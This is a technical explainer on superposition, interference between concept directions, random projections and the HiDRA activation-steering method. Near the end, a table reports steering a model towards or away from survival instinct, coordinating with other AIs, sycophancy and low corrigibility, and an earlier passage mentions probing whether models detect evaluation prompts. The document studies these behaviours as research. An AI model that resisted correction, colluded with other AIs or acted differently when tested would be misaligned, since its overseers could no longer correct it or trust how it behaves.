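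The months of the year form a similar ring in WikiText, where January occurs more often with December and February than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months lay on a circle in their first two principal components. The directions for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder accounted for 98 percent of the variance in which months were present. As the researchers widened the layer, the months became nearly perpendicular, but the Roman numerals, another ordered group, still overlapped.

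Embeddings can also form a circle when the concepts are uncorrelated. In the same study, a network learned to add numbers modulo 113 from data in which every pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated. Their embeddings still formed circles, because the network assigned each number an angle and computed with its sine and cosine. Keeping only the directions for those values left accuracy at 94 percent, while removing them reduced it to 3 percent. Such a circle represents a few quantities that vary from number to number, so the numbers need not be separate concepts in superposition.

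### Unusual combinations

Constructive interference depends on the words that usually appear together all being present. If only one of the ten words appears, all ten have a reading of 0.1. If nine appear, all ten have a reading of 0.9, including the absent word. Any decoder would have this problem because all ten words share a single direction.

The trained network showed a milder version of this effect. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it explained more than half of the variance in real text, but almost none when each word appeared alone in the input. Other words improved the estimate in 81 percent of the validation samples containing "Beatles" and in 81 percent of those containing "Christmas". When "Christmas" appeared alone, the network's estimate for it was only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" and "day" supplied much of the rest.

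The network must also avoid detecting "Christmas" in every passage about December. A negative constant and a ReLU remove the moderate readings that related words produce by themselves, but they also weaken the estimate when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. The estimate for "mbar", the abbreviation for millibars, depended even more on context. Weather terms improved it in every sample that contained "mbar", and the network could not detect "mbar" at all in unfamiliar contexts.

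Overlap helps when the active concepts occur together about as often as they did in training, and causes errors when they don't. This complicates the distinction between guarantees for typical inputs and guarantees for every input, because correlations can make a readout more accurate on typical inputs than random directions would, while making its errors on rare combinations larger and more predictable.

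Both mechanisms can operate in one network. With 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. Even words for which the network explained less than 30 percent of the variance formed sensible clusters, so a concept's meaningful position among related concepts is not evidence that the network represents it accurately.

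### Overlap, frequency and strength

Overlap matters only when both concepts are active, so Costa and Tolooshams define effective interference as the overlap multiplied by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Pairs that differ greatly in these three factors can have the same effective interference.

| Pair of concepts | Overlap | Both active | Average product of strengths | Effective interference |
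|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often together, weak | 0.2 | 5% of inputs | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Rarely together, strong | 0.2 | 0.1% of inputs | 25 | 0.005 |
| Never together | 0.9 | 0% of inputs | – | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average, but when both concepts are active, the interaction is 0.1 for the first pair and 5 for the second. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the three factors as well as their product.

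The measure describes how much interactions between concepts contribute to the squared length of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. If two concepts have strengths 3 and 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the squared length of their sum is $9 + 4 + 2(0.2)(3)(2) = 15.4$. The interaction accounts for 2.4 of this, or 16 percent. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive interaction constructive and a negative one destructive, but these labels describe only the sign. A positive interaction can make a reading less accurate, as it does here, where projecting the sum onto the first concept's direction gives 3.4 instead of 3.

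An autoencoder can correct this error in four ways. Suppose that in training, the second concept was always active at strength 2 when the first was active at strength 3. The table shows the first concept's reading on such an input and on an unusual one where the second concept is missing.

| Adjustment | Second concept present | Second concept missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Make the two concept directions perpendicular | 3.00 | 3.00 |
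| Add a constant of −0.4 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Multiply the reading by 0.88 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Use a separate readout direction, perpendicular to the second concept's | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The constant and the multiplier correct only the average interference, so they underestimate the concept when its companion is missing, much as the bag-of-words network did with "Christmas". The other two adjustments work on both inputs, but an autoencoder with more concepts than dimensions cannot apply them to every pair.

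Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of the language model Pythia-160M. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions and about 40 active concepts per input. When they allowed only the first adjustment, the total squared overlap among all directions rose during training, but squared effective interference fell from its peak. Training had separated the directions that were active together and let the others overlap. When they allowed a constant or a multiplier, the learned values closely followed the predicted ones.

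Autoencoders with separate readout directions had the most positive interference. The absolute values of their interactions added up to about 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's average squared length. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, leaving a net positive contribution of about 15 to 25 percent.

The first of these figures is not evidence against random directions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, and 40 equally strong concepts with random directions would give about 112 percent by the same measure. Unequal strengths would lower this, possibly to the observed range. The positive net contribution of 15 to 25 percent does differ from what random directions would give, which is about zero. However, it was measured using directions that an autoencoder learned, which may differ from those the network uses.

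### Activating two sets of concepts at once

Steering a model towards two things at once adds two vectors, $a$ and $b$, each of which may combine several concepts. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, analyses how this affects the reading of a third concept that should stay inactive. If the third direction $u$ is random relative to both vectors, the average squared reading is

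$$E\left[(u\cdot(a+b))^2\right] = \frac{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2+2\,a\cdot b}{d}$$

The first two terms are the leakage that $a$ and $b$ would each produce alone, and the third comes from their alignment. For vectors of length one with a dot product of 0.5, the alignment raises the typical leakage by 22 percent. For vectors of equal length, even perfect alignment only doubles the average squared leakage. Zhou's formula gives the alignment term a factor of about $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $1/d$, which greatly exaggerates its effect on a random third direction.

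A third concept related to both vectors is more likely to be falsely detected. If its direction overlaps each of them by 0.3, activating either one gives a reading of 0.3, but activating both gives 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only activating both causes a false detection.

Zhou also examines how a ReLU affects interference. Random interference with standard deviation $\sigma$ averages zero, but a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the average to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. A later neuron that adds up many such outputs therefore receives a positive total even if the original interference would have cancelled. For 50 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the average is about 0.04 per absent concept. Subtracting ½ before the ReLU reduces this average to less than a ten-millionth, so the effect matters mainly for readouts with little or no negative constant.

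Using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, Zhou took concept directions from the vision-language model Qwen-VL and activated increasing numbers of them. False activations began with fewer active directions than the theory predicts for random directions. A positive mean overlap would produce this result, but the evidence is weak because the random baseline was calculated rather than measured in a matching experiment.

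### Patterns that recur across models

If correlations in the data determine the overlaps, two networks trained from different random starting points should have similar patterns of interference. The patterns should be unrelated if the overlaps are accidents of training.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. Each network had three times as many classes as dimensions. They trained ten networks for each setting, computed the overlap between every pair of class directions in each network, and correlated these overlaps across networks. Independent random directions would give a correlation of about zero.

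| Which classes are active together | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Neighbours on a ring that includes all classes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Correlations that link all the classes leave little freedom in how to arrange them. In image classifiers trained on four datasets, agreement between runs from different starting points was 0.80 to 0.99, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions.

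Stevinson and colleagues found one exception. When they started from a model already trained on millions of other images, it classified one of the datasets almost perfectly. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. The researchers suggest that the shared pattern reflects which classes a network confuses, so the pattern disappears when the network can tell them apart.

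In the small networks, classes that were active in fixed pairs received perpendicular directions, whereas related words in the bag-of-words experiments clustered together. The difference in tasks probably matters, because a network that has to identify which of two active classes has more evidence loses accuracy if their directions overlap, while one that only has to indicate that both words are present can use each as evidence for the other. Separate pairs also lack the low-rank structure that lets a few dimensions account for a large group of words.

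Language models also show some agreement on which unrelated concepts overlap. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared sparse-autoencoder directions from two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They collected 459,229 pairs of concepts with unrelated descriptions whose directions overlapped by more than 0.4 in both models. In 512 dimensions, the width of the smaller model, 0.4 is nine standard deviations for random directions, so chance cannot explain overlaps this large.

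It is less clear whether the concepts are unrelated. When two language models judged the pairs, at least one found a plausible link in 27.7 percent of them. In a separate test, a judge had to choose the more related of two pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the pair with the higher overlap 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges dismissed a link between Beethoven and expressions of frustration, but the researchers suggest that this overlap may reflect writing about the composer's deafness. Some overlaps may therefore reflect associations that a short description misses. A language model also wrote the descriptions, and errors in them could make related concepts look unrelated.

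The patterns carried over only partly to larger models from the Llama and Gemma families. For places, numbers and scientific terms, words linked to overlapping concepts in the small models usually shifted the larger models' predictions slightly more than random words did, by at most six percentage points. For several other types of concept, Gong and colleagues found no clear transfer.

### Where random noise remains a fair approximation

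The random-noise view works best for concepts that are rarely active and only weakly correlated with the others. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls overlap between such concepts incidental and gives marine biology and abstract algebra as an example. The two seldom occur in the same text, so a network can reuse dimensions for them with little harm. When they do occur together, nothing in particular makes their overlap positive or negative. The paper uses "structural interference" for overlap that comes from a relationship between concepts, such as the order of the days of the week. In its illustration, the directions for rock, paper and scissors are 120 degrees apart in one plane, and those for heads and tails are opposite each other along a line perpendicular to that plane. Interference is strong within each game and zero between them.

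Most inputs probably contain both related and unrelated concepts. Suppose that 50 other concepts are active in 4,096 dimensions. Five are related to the concept being read and overlap it by 0.2, while the other 45 have random directions. The mean overlap is then 0.02, as in the first calculation, and the interference is again about 1.0, but nearly all of it comes from the five related concepts. A decoder that estimates their strengths and subtracts their contributions is left with random interference of about 0.10 from the other 45, to which the usual tail bounds apply. If the same mean overlap is spread evenly over all 50 concepts, no small group causes most of the interference, and the random formula fails for the whole input.

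Interference for the same concept can therefore be nearly random in one text and systematic in another. This may be why Goldberg and colleagues found that projections formed a bell curve for tokens without a concept, but also found a "person" direction that responded to a reflected dog.

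## Projecting whole activation vectors onto many random directions

Researchers also project activation vectors onto many random directions at once. A few hundred projections can replace the original activations, which saves computation in some tasks. The replacement is misleading when researchers label the directions with concept names.

### How much of the gap between two classes survives

Suppose that two classes of input, such as questions and statements, have mean activation vectors a distance $L$ apart, and we keep only the projections onto $r$ random perpendicular directions out of $d$. As in the proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the squared gap then averages $rL^2/d$, so the gap itself is about

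$$L\sqrt{\frac{r}{d}}$$

At $d=768$ and $r=128$, about 41 percent of the gap survives, give or take 2 percentage points.

The variation within the classes affects how much harder they become to tell apart. If each class has standard deviation $\sigma$ in all $d$ directions, the standard deviation along the remaining directions stays at $\sigma$ while the gap between the classes shrinks. The table shows the effect on a gap of $8\sigma$ in 4,096 dimensions, with a threshold halfway between the projected means.

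| Random directions kept | Remaining gap | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (all) | $8\sigma$ | 0.003% |
| 1,024 | $4\sigma$ | 2.3% |
| 256 | $2\sigma$ | 16% |
| 1 | $0.125\sigma$ | 47.5% |

The last row helps to explain why single random directions failed to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. A gap of $0.125\sigma$ gives an AUROC of about 0.535, or 0.465 if the direction points the other way. The study tested 100 prompts of each kind, which gives the AUROC a sampling error of about 0.04, so even two classes that are almost perfectly separable in the full space would have looked inseparable along one random direction.

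### The test on GPT-2 Small

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* tested the square-root rule on individual activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, where $d=768$. For each text, it measured the margin, which is the distance from the activation vector after the true next token to the nearest vector that a different token would have produced. It compared margins before and after projection onto random subspaces, onto the $r$ directions in which small changes affect the model's prediction loss most, and onto the remaining $d-r$ directions. The table gives the median margins as percentages of the full margin.

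| $r$ | Rule for $r$ directions | Random | Loss-sensitive | Rule for $d-r$ directions | Remaining directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| 64 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| 128 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.4 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 256 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

The derivation gives only an upper limit for the average margin, because a different token may become the nearest one after projection. The measurements came close to that limit anyway. (The study also rounded the activations to 8 bits, which may be why one value lies slightly above it.)

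The study concludes that the remaining directions are especially aligned with the differences between tokens, since they keep far more of the margin than a random subspace does. But the random subspace has only $r$ dimensions, while there are $d-r$ remaining directions. For 640 directions, the rule predicts 91.3 percent, and the measured value is 92.0 percent. Neither group of directions differs much from a random group of the same size.

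A random subspace keeps a fraction $r/d$ of the squared length on average, even when activations vary much more in some directions than in others, because its own orientation is random. In GPT-2 Small, for example, differences between activation vectors varied about 30 times as much along the strongest direction as along an average one. Across ten models with 768 to 5,120 dimensions, the fraction kept by random 128-dimensional subspaces, averaged over ten draws, was within 0.0021 of $r/d$. A fixed subspace can keep much more or much less than $r/d$.

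### Variation that occupies few dimensions

If the variation within each class occupies only a few dimensions, random directions do much better than the first table suggests. Suppose that each class varies with standard deviation $\sigma$ along $D$ perpendicular directions, one of which is the direction of the gap, and not at all along the others. We project onto $r$ independent random directions and read the result along the projected gap. The other $D-1$ directions of variation were perpendicular to the gap before, but afterwards they overlap it by about $1/\sqrt r$, as random directions in $r$ dimensions do. Each adds $\sigma^2/r$ to the variance of the reading, so the total is

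$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{D-1}{r}\right)$$

and the ratio of the gap to the noise falls by a factor of only about $\sqrt{1+D/r}$. With $D=40$ and $r=200$, a gap of $8\sigma$ becomes equivalent to one of $7.3\sigma$, and the error rate rises from 0.003 to 0.013 percent. If the variation filled all 4,096 dimensions, the same number of directions would leave a gap of $1.8\sigma$ and an error rate of 19 percent.

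The same factor appears in a theory of how a brain or a network could learn a new concept from a few examples. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) took ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, and kept its weights fixed. They then chose 1,000 new categories, such as the coati and the numbat. To learn a pair of categories, they averaged the activation vectors of a few training images from each and assigned every test image to the nearer average. This is a linear readout along the line between the two averages. Its accuracy was 92.0 percent with one training image per category and 98.6 percent with five. With an untrained network, five images gave only about 56 percent.

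Their formula predicts the error for images of concept $a$ when the alternative is concept $b$. Let $R_a^2$ be the mean squared distance of concept $a$'s images from their centre, let $S$ be the squared distance between the two centres divided by $R_a^2$, and let $n$ be the number of training images per concept. Then, keeping only the main terms,

$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac12\cdot\frac{S+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/n}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{nD}+\dfrac{O_b}{n}+O_a}}$$

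and the error rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds this signal-to-noise ratio.

The second term in the numerator is a bias against the concept with more varied images. That concept's average is less precise, so its images tend to lie further from the average. With one training image each for two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the classifier correctly identified 87 percent of the prairie gentians but only 44 percent of the plumbagos.

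$O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much each concept varies along the line between the centres. Adding training images shrinks every noise term except $O_a$, which describes variation in the test images. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, which applies the theory to people, adds a term for two concepts that vary in similar directions.

The dimension $D$ here is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is a concept's variance along its $i$-th principal direction,

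$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

which equals the number of directions if all the variances are the same, and less if a few dominate. A higher dimension makes learning from few examples easier. A single training image differs from its concept's centre in ways that have nothing to do with the test image, and in $D$ dimensions two such deviations overlap by only about $1/\sqrt D$. For two equally varied concepts with $S=0.5$ and no variation along the line between them, one training image gives an error rate of 29 percent in five dimensions and 7 percent in 35.

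In the first noise term, doubling the dimension helps as much as doubling the number of training images. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* gives a formula for tasks that share hidden variables, and it also multiplies the dimension by the number of examples.

### How many projections or neurons are enough

For $r$ random projections, Sorscher and colleagues give

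$$\text{SNR}(r)=\frac{\text{SNR}_\infty}{\sqrt{1+D_\infty/r}},\qquad \frac{1}{D(r)}=\frac{1}{D_\infty}+\frac1r$$

where the subscript ∞ marks the value with unlimited neurons. In ResNet50's feature layer, $D_\infty$ was about 35, so 200 projections keep 92 percent of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a brain area that represents objects, it was about 12, and 200 projections keep 97 percent.

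Results for both random combinations of neurons and random samples of single neurons followed the curves the formulas predicted. About 200 neurons supported learning nearly as well as all the available ones. A randomly chosen neuron was therefore about as useful for learning as a random direction, even if neurons are easier to interpret. The macaque recordings covered only 168 neurons in this area, though, so any comparison with a much larger population relies on extrapolating the formula.

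Recording too few neurons also makes the representation look simpler than it is. With 20 neurons, a concept whose images vary in 35 dimensions would appear to vary in about 13.

### Accurate classifiers from meaningless concept scores

A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on named concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "black crown", and then chooses a class from those scores alone. The scores are supposed to explain the choice. In the post-hoc version, researchers keep an existing network fixed, fit one projection of its activations for each concept, and train a new classifier on the resulting scores.

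Earlier work had found that such classifiers can be accurate even if the projections are random. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed this and show why it can happen. Suppose that all activation vectors lie in a subspace of 100 dimensions. Each can be written as $h=Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are 100 perpendicular unit vectors and $z$ is a list of 100 coordinates. Random concept scores are $c=Ph$, where each row of $P$ is one random direction, so

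$$c=(PU)\,z$$

If there are at least 100 scores, this system of equations has exactly one solution for $z$ with probability 1 over the random draw of $P$. The new classifier can solve for $z$, reconstruct the activation vector and apply the original network's final layer to it, which gives the same predictions as the original network. If the scores are linear, these steps combine into one matrix, so a linear classifier is enough. Applying an invertible function such as tanh to each score also preserves all the information, but the classifier then has to undo it.

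We could label the first random direction "yellow belly" and the second "black crown", and the classifier would be just as accurate. Its explanations would refer to the birds' bellies and crowns even though the scores have no particular connection with either.

Reconstructing the activations from exactly 100 scores can turn small errors in the scores into large errors in the result, because some changes in the activations barely affect any score. Using 200 scores largely solves this. If we scale the scores to preserve lengths on average, errors grow by a factor of at most about 3.4. The reconstruction combines nearly all the scores, so a classifier limited to a few scores per class cannot easily reproduce it.

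Real activations may lie on a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions rather than in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for such surfaces to argue that a modest number of random scores can still preserve the information, though the classifier may have to be nonlinear. This strengthens an earlier result in which the expected error vanished only as the number of scores approached $d$.

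High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, especially if there are more scores than dimensions in the activations' subspace. Accuracy clearly above that of the same number of random scores is better evidence that the directions matter for the task, but it doesn't confirm their names. Confirming the names requires comparing the scores with correct concept labels on images from the task itself.

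Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness by this comparison and identify two reasons why scores fail it. First, a projection fitted to one set of images may not work on another where the same concept looks different. They estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Second, a vision-language model that labels the concepts may make consistent mistakes, such as always reporting sky and clouds together. Random mistakes can cancel out over many images, but consistent ones become part of the learned direction.

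### Networks that store the same concepts along different directions

Random projections can also make two networks look less alike than they are. Researchers often compare networks by giving both the same inputs. In representational similarity analysis, they compute the similarity between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs within each network, then correlate the two lists of similarities. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated this correlation in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* for two networks that represent the same concepts with the same strengths, but along different random directions.

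The dot product between two activation vectors depends on the concepts' strengths and on the table of overlaps between concept directions. If the strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the correlation between the two networks' lists is approximately the cosine between their tables of overlaps, with each table treated as one long vector. For $m$ random directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, both tables have $m$ ones on the diagonal. Their other entries, about $m^2$ of them, have an average square of $1/d$ and are unrelated between the networks. The dot product of the tables is therefore about $m$, while the squared length of each is about $m+m^2/d$, so

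$$\text{similarity}\approx\frac{m}{m+m^2/d}=\frac{d}{d+m}$$

Networks that represent the same 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions would have a measured similarity of only about 0.04. Liu, Issa and colleagues obtain nearly the same expression, $d/(d+m+1)$, for directions with Gaussian entries. They also prove that a second common measure, linear centred kernel alignment, has the same limit. In simulations, both measures followed the predictions closely, and a measure based on linear regression behaved similarly.

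This is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Each network's directions act as a random projection from $m$ dimensions to $d$, which preserves dot products to within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the product of the vectors' lengths. But when the concepts are uncorrelated, the original dot products between different inputs are typically only $1/\sqrt m$ of that product. If $m$ exceeds $d$, the distortion is larger than the differences the measure is supposed to compare.

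The effect can even make pairs of networks that share fewer concepts look more similar than pairs that share more. Suppose each network represents 10,000 concepts. Two networks with 1,000 dimensions that share all their concepts have a similarity of about 0.09, while two with 4,000 dimensions that share only half have a similarity of about 0.14. Liu, Issa and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with partly shared concepts.

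When the concepts are sparse enough, a decoder can undo the compression. The researchers trained pairs of small autoencoders on the same synthetic concepts from different random starting points. Their activations became less similar as the layers narrowed, but the concept strengths that one autoencoder recovered predicted the other's activations almost perfectly until the layer was too narrow for recovery to work. With sparse autoencoders trained on the image models DINO and CLIP, similarity was also higher between the autoencoders' outputs than between the raw activations. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, since an autoencoder may also discard variation that only one of the models has.

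The measured similarity is low only if the directions in the two networks are unrelated. Networks trained on the same data can learn related directions, as in the image classifiers whose overlaps Stevinson and colleagues compared across runs, which would raise the measured similarity.

### Random projection followed by a nonlinear function

So far we have used only linear projections, which can reveal a difference between the means of two classes. If the means are equal, every projection has the same mean for both classes, however many directions we use. For example, a concept might be active at strength 1 on 10 percent of the inputs in one class and at strength 2 on 5 percent in the other. Its mean strength is 0.1 in both classes, so it doesn't appear in the difference of means, which is usually used to compute steering vectors. But its variance is 0.09 in the first class and 0.19 in the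 second.

HiDRA, a method that Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, introduced in June 2026, uses a nonlinear function to make such differences visible. It projects each activation vector onto 8,192 or 16,384 random directions, usually more than the vector has dimensions, and applies a LeakyReLU to every projection. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope $s$ between 0 and 1. HiDRA computes the difference of means between the two classes in this larger space and adds a multiple of it there. It then reverses the LeakyReLU and maps the result back to the original space. If $A$ is the matrix of random directions, $\phi$ the LeakyReLU and $v$ the difference of means in the larger space, the steered vector is

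$$h_{\text{new}} = A^{\dagger}\,\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(Ah)+\alpha v\big)$$

The pseudo-inverse $A^\dagger$ finds the activation vector whose projections best fit the changed values. Without the LeakyReLU, the formula reduces to ordinary steering, because mapping $Ah+\alpha v$ back gives $h$ plus $\alpha$ times the ordinary difference of means. Any advantage over ordinary steering must therefore come from the LeakyReLU.

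### How a difference in variance becomes a difference in means

Take one random direction $a$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. Under the additive model, with concept strengths that vary independently and a residual that has the same distribution in both classes, the projection $a\cdot h$ has these moments in class $A$:

$$\text{mean}_A=\sum_j \bar f_{A,j}\,(a\cdot w_j),\qquad \text{variance}_A=\sum_j \sigma_{A,j}^2\,(a\cdot w_j)^2+\text{residual}$$

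Here $\bar f_{A,j}$ and $\sigma_{A,j}^2$ are the mean and variance of concept $j$'s strength in class $A$. The formulas for class $B$ have the same form. The difference between the class means is $a\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the ordinary difference-of-means vector. It averages zero over random directions and has a typical size of $\|\mu\|$. The residual cancels from the difference between the variances, and $(a\cdot w_j)^2$ averages 1, so that difference averages

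$$\Delta=\sum_j\left(\sigma_{A,j}^2-\sigma_{B,j}^2\right)$$

The LeakyReLU turns this into a difference in means because it treats positive and negative values differently. Suppose that the projections are 1 or −1 in class $B$ and 3 or −3 in class $A$, with equal probability. Both means are zero. With a slope of 0.5, the values become 1 and −0.5 in class $B$, with a mean of 0.25, and 3 and −1.5 in class $A$, with a mean of 0.75. In general,

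$$\phi(t)=\frac{1+s}{2}\,t+\frac{1-s}{2}\,|t|$$

The first part is linear and captures the ordinary difference of means. The second depends on the absolute value, which is larger on average when a projection centred on zero varies more. For a Gaussian projection with mean zero, its mean after the LeakyReLU is about $0.4(1-s)$ times its standard deviation.

The effect weakens if the projections are not centred on zero. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the average absolute value by 0.80 when the mean is 0, but by only 0.32 when the mean is 2. When the mean is far from zero, nearly all values have the same sign, so the LeakyReLU acts like a linear function.

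### What the theorem guarantees

Pham and colleagues prove a lower bound on the part of the new difference of means that comes from absolute values, $v_{\text{abs}}$, averaged over all possible random directions:

$$\|v_{\text{abs}}\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{(1-s)^2\kappa^2}{8}\,\Delta^2-\frac{(1-s)^2}{4}\,\|\mu\|^2$$

The number $\kappa$ comes from a technical assumption about the projections. A squared length can never be negative, so the bound is informative only if the right-hand side is positive, which requires

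$$|\Delta|>\frac{\sqrt2\,\|\mu\|}{\kappa}$$

This condition does not depend on the slope $s$, and it means that the theorem guarantees a gain only when the variance gap is large compared with the mean gap. Although the theorem treats $\kappa$ as a constant, it has to be smaller for activations on a larger scale, because $\Delta$ grows with the square of the scale while $\|\mu\|$ grows linearly. As a rough example, suppose that both classes are centred near zero, with total variances of 110 and 100, so that a typical activation vector has a length of about 10. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.04, and the bound is positive only if the class means are less than 0.28 apart, or about 3 percent of that length. The means of classes that ordinary steering can already distinguish well may easily be farther apart than this.

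Opposite variance gaps also cancel in $\Delta$. If one concept varies more in class $A$ and another varies more in class $B$ by the same amount, $\Delta$ is zero and the bound is useless. The absolute values can still reveal a difference, because each random direction overlaps one concept more than the other. With many concepts, however, opposite gaps mostly cancel along each random direction too. For 100 perpendicular concepts whose variances each differ by 1 between the classes, the variance gap along a typical random direction is about 101 if all the differences have the same sign, but about 14 if half have each sign.

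Pham and colleagues also show that the extra part improves class separation, measured as the squared gap between the means relative to the variation within classes. Here they assume that the linear and absolute-value parts are uncorrelated within the classes, which is generally false if the activations are not centred on zero.

Better separation in the larger space does not by itself mean better steering, as the example with projections of ±1 and ±3 shows. If the activation is a single number and the two directions are opposite, an activation of 1 has projections of 1 and −1. A LeakyReLU with slope 0.5 turns these into 1 and −0.5. The class means in the larger space differ by 0.5 in both coordinates. Adding this difference gives 1.5 and 0, reversing the LeakyReLU leaves them unchanged, and mapping back gives 0.75. Steering has therefore shrunk the activation from 1 to 0.75, although the target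 class has values of ±3. A variance gap adds the same amount for a direction and its opposite, and these additions largely cancel when mapped back. The theorem therefore better explains why a classifier could use the lifted activations than why steering would improve.

### Truthfulness, multiple choice and general ability

The first relevant experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Pham and colleagues split 81 questions into one part for finding the steering direction and another for testing it. Two fine-tuned language models judged whether the answers were true and whether they were informative, and the main score is the percentage judged true multiplied by the percentage judged informative. The comparison method, Mean-AcT, also steers with differences of means, but in the original space.

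| Method | Gemma-2-2B, true × informative | Gemma-2-2B, true | Llama-3-8B, true × informative | Llama-3-8B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.5% | 70.0% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Mean-AcT, all tokens | 40.6% | 62.5% | 37.1% | 55.0% |
| HiDRA, all tokens | 42.2% | 62.5% | 39.1% | 57.5% |
| Mean-AcT, prompt only | 39.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| HiDRA, prompt only | 42.7% | 67.5% | 36.8% | 52.5% |

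HiDRA had the higher combined score in every comparison, by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. HiDRA is meant to increase truthfulness, but on Gemma-2-2B every kind of steering lowered the share of true answers. The combined score rose because more answers were informative, about 63 percent with HiDRA applied only to the prompt, compared with 55 percent without steering.

The differences are also small for a test of about 40 questions, where one answer changes the share of true answers by 2.5 points. The researchers reported each method's best result among 11 steering strengths. For HiDRA, they also tried two settings for the number of random directions, which gave it more chances to score well by luck.

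General ability changed little on shortened versions of five standard benchmarks. The largest drop with HiDRA was on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, where Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 53.4 to 49.7. Mean-AcT lowered the same score to 50.7. Llama-3-8B gained 1.6 points on MMLU and lost 2.3 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

In the second experiment, the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B-IT at one layer towards or away from six behaviours and tested each with 50 multiple-choice questions. They tried two strengths in each direction and reported the better result. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. CAA (contrastive activation addition) adds an ordinary difference of means.

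| Behaviour | No steering | Away, CAA | Away, HiDRA | Towards, CAA | Towards, HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
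| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

HiDRA suppressed all six behaviours more strongly than CAA, lowering their average probability to 0.14, compared with 0.23 for CAA. When steering towards the behaviours, HiDRA did slightly better on five and much worse on the preference for immediate rewards, and both methods averaged 0.62. HiDRA also did better than a method that steers with sparse-autoencoder concepts, for every behaviour and in both directions.

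The same nominal strength may change the activations by different amounts in the two methods, because inverting the LeakyReLU enlarges changes to negative projections. Comparing the methods at matched sizes of change would show whether HiDRA finds a better direction or only makes a larger change.

HiDRA needs no training, but it adds computation. For Llama-3-8B with 8,192 random directions, the two extra matrix multiplications add about 67 million multiplications per token at each steered layer, compared with about 220 million for the layer's own weights.
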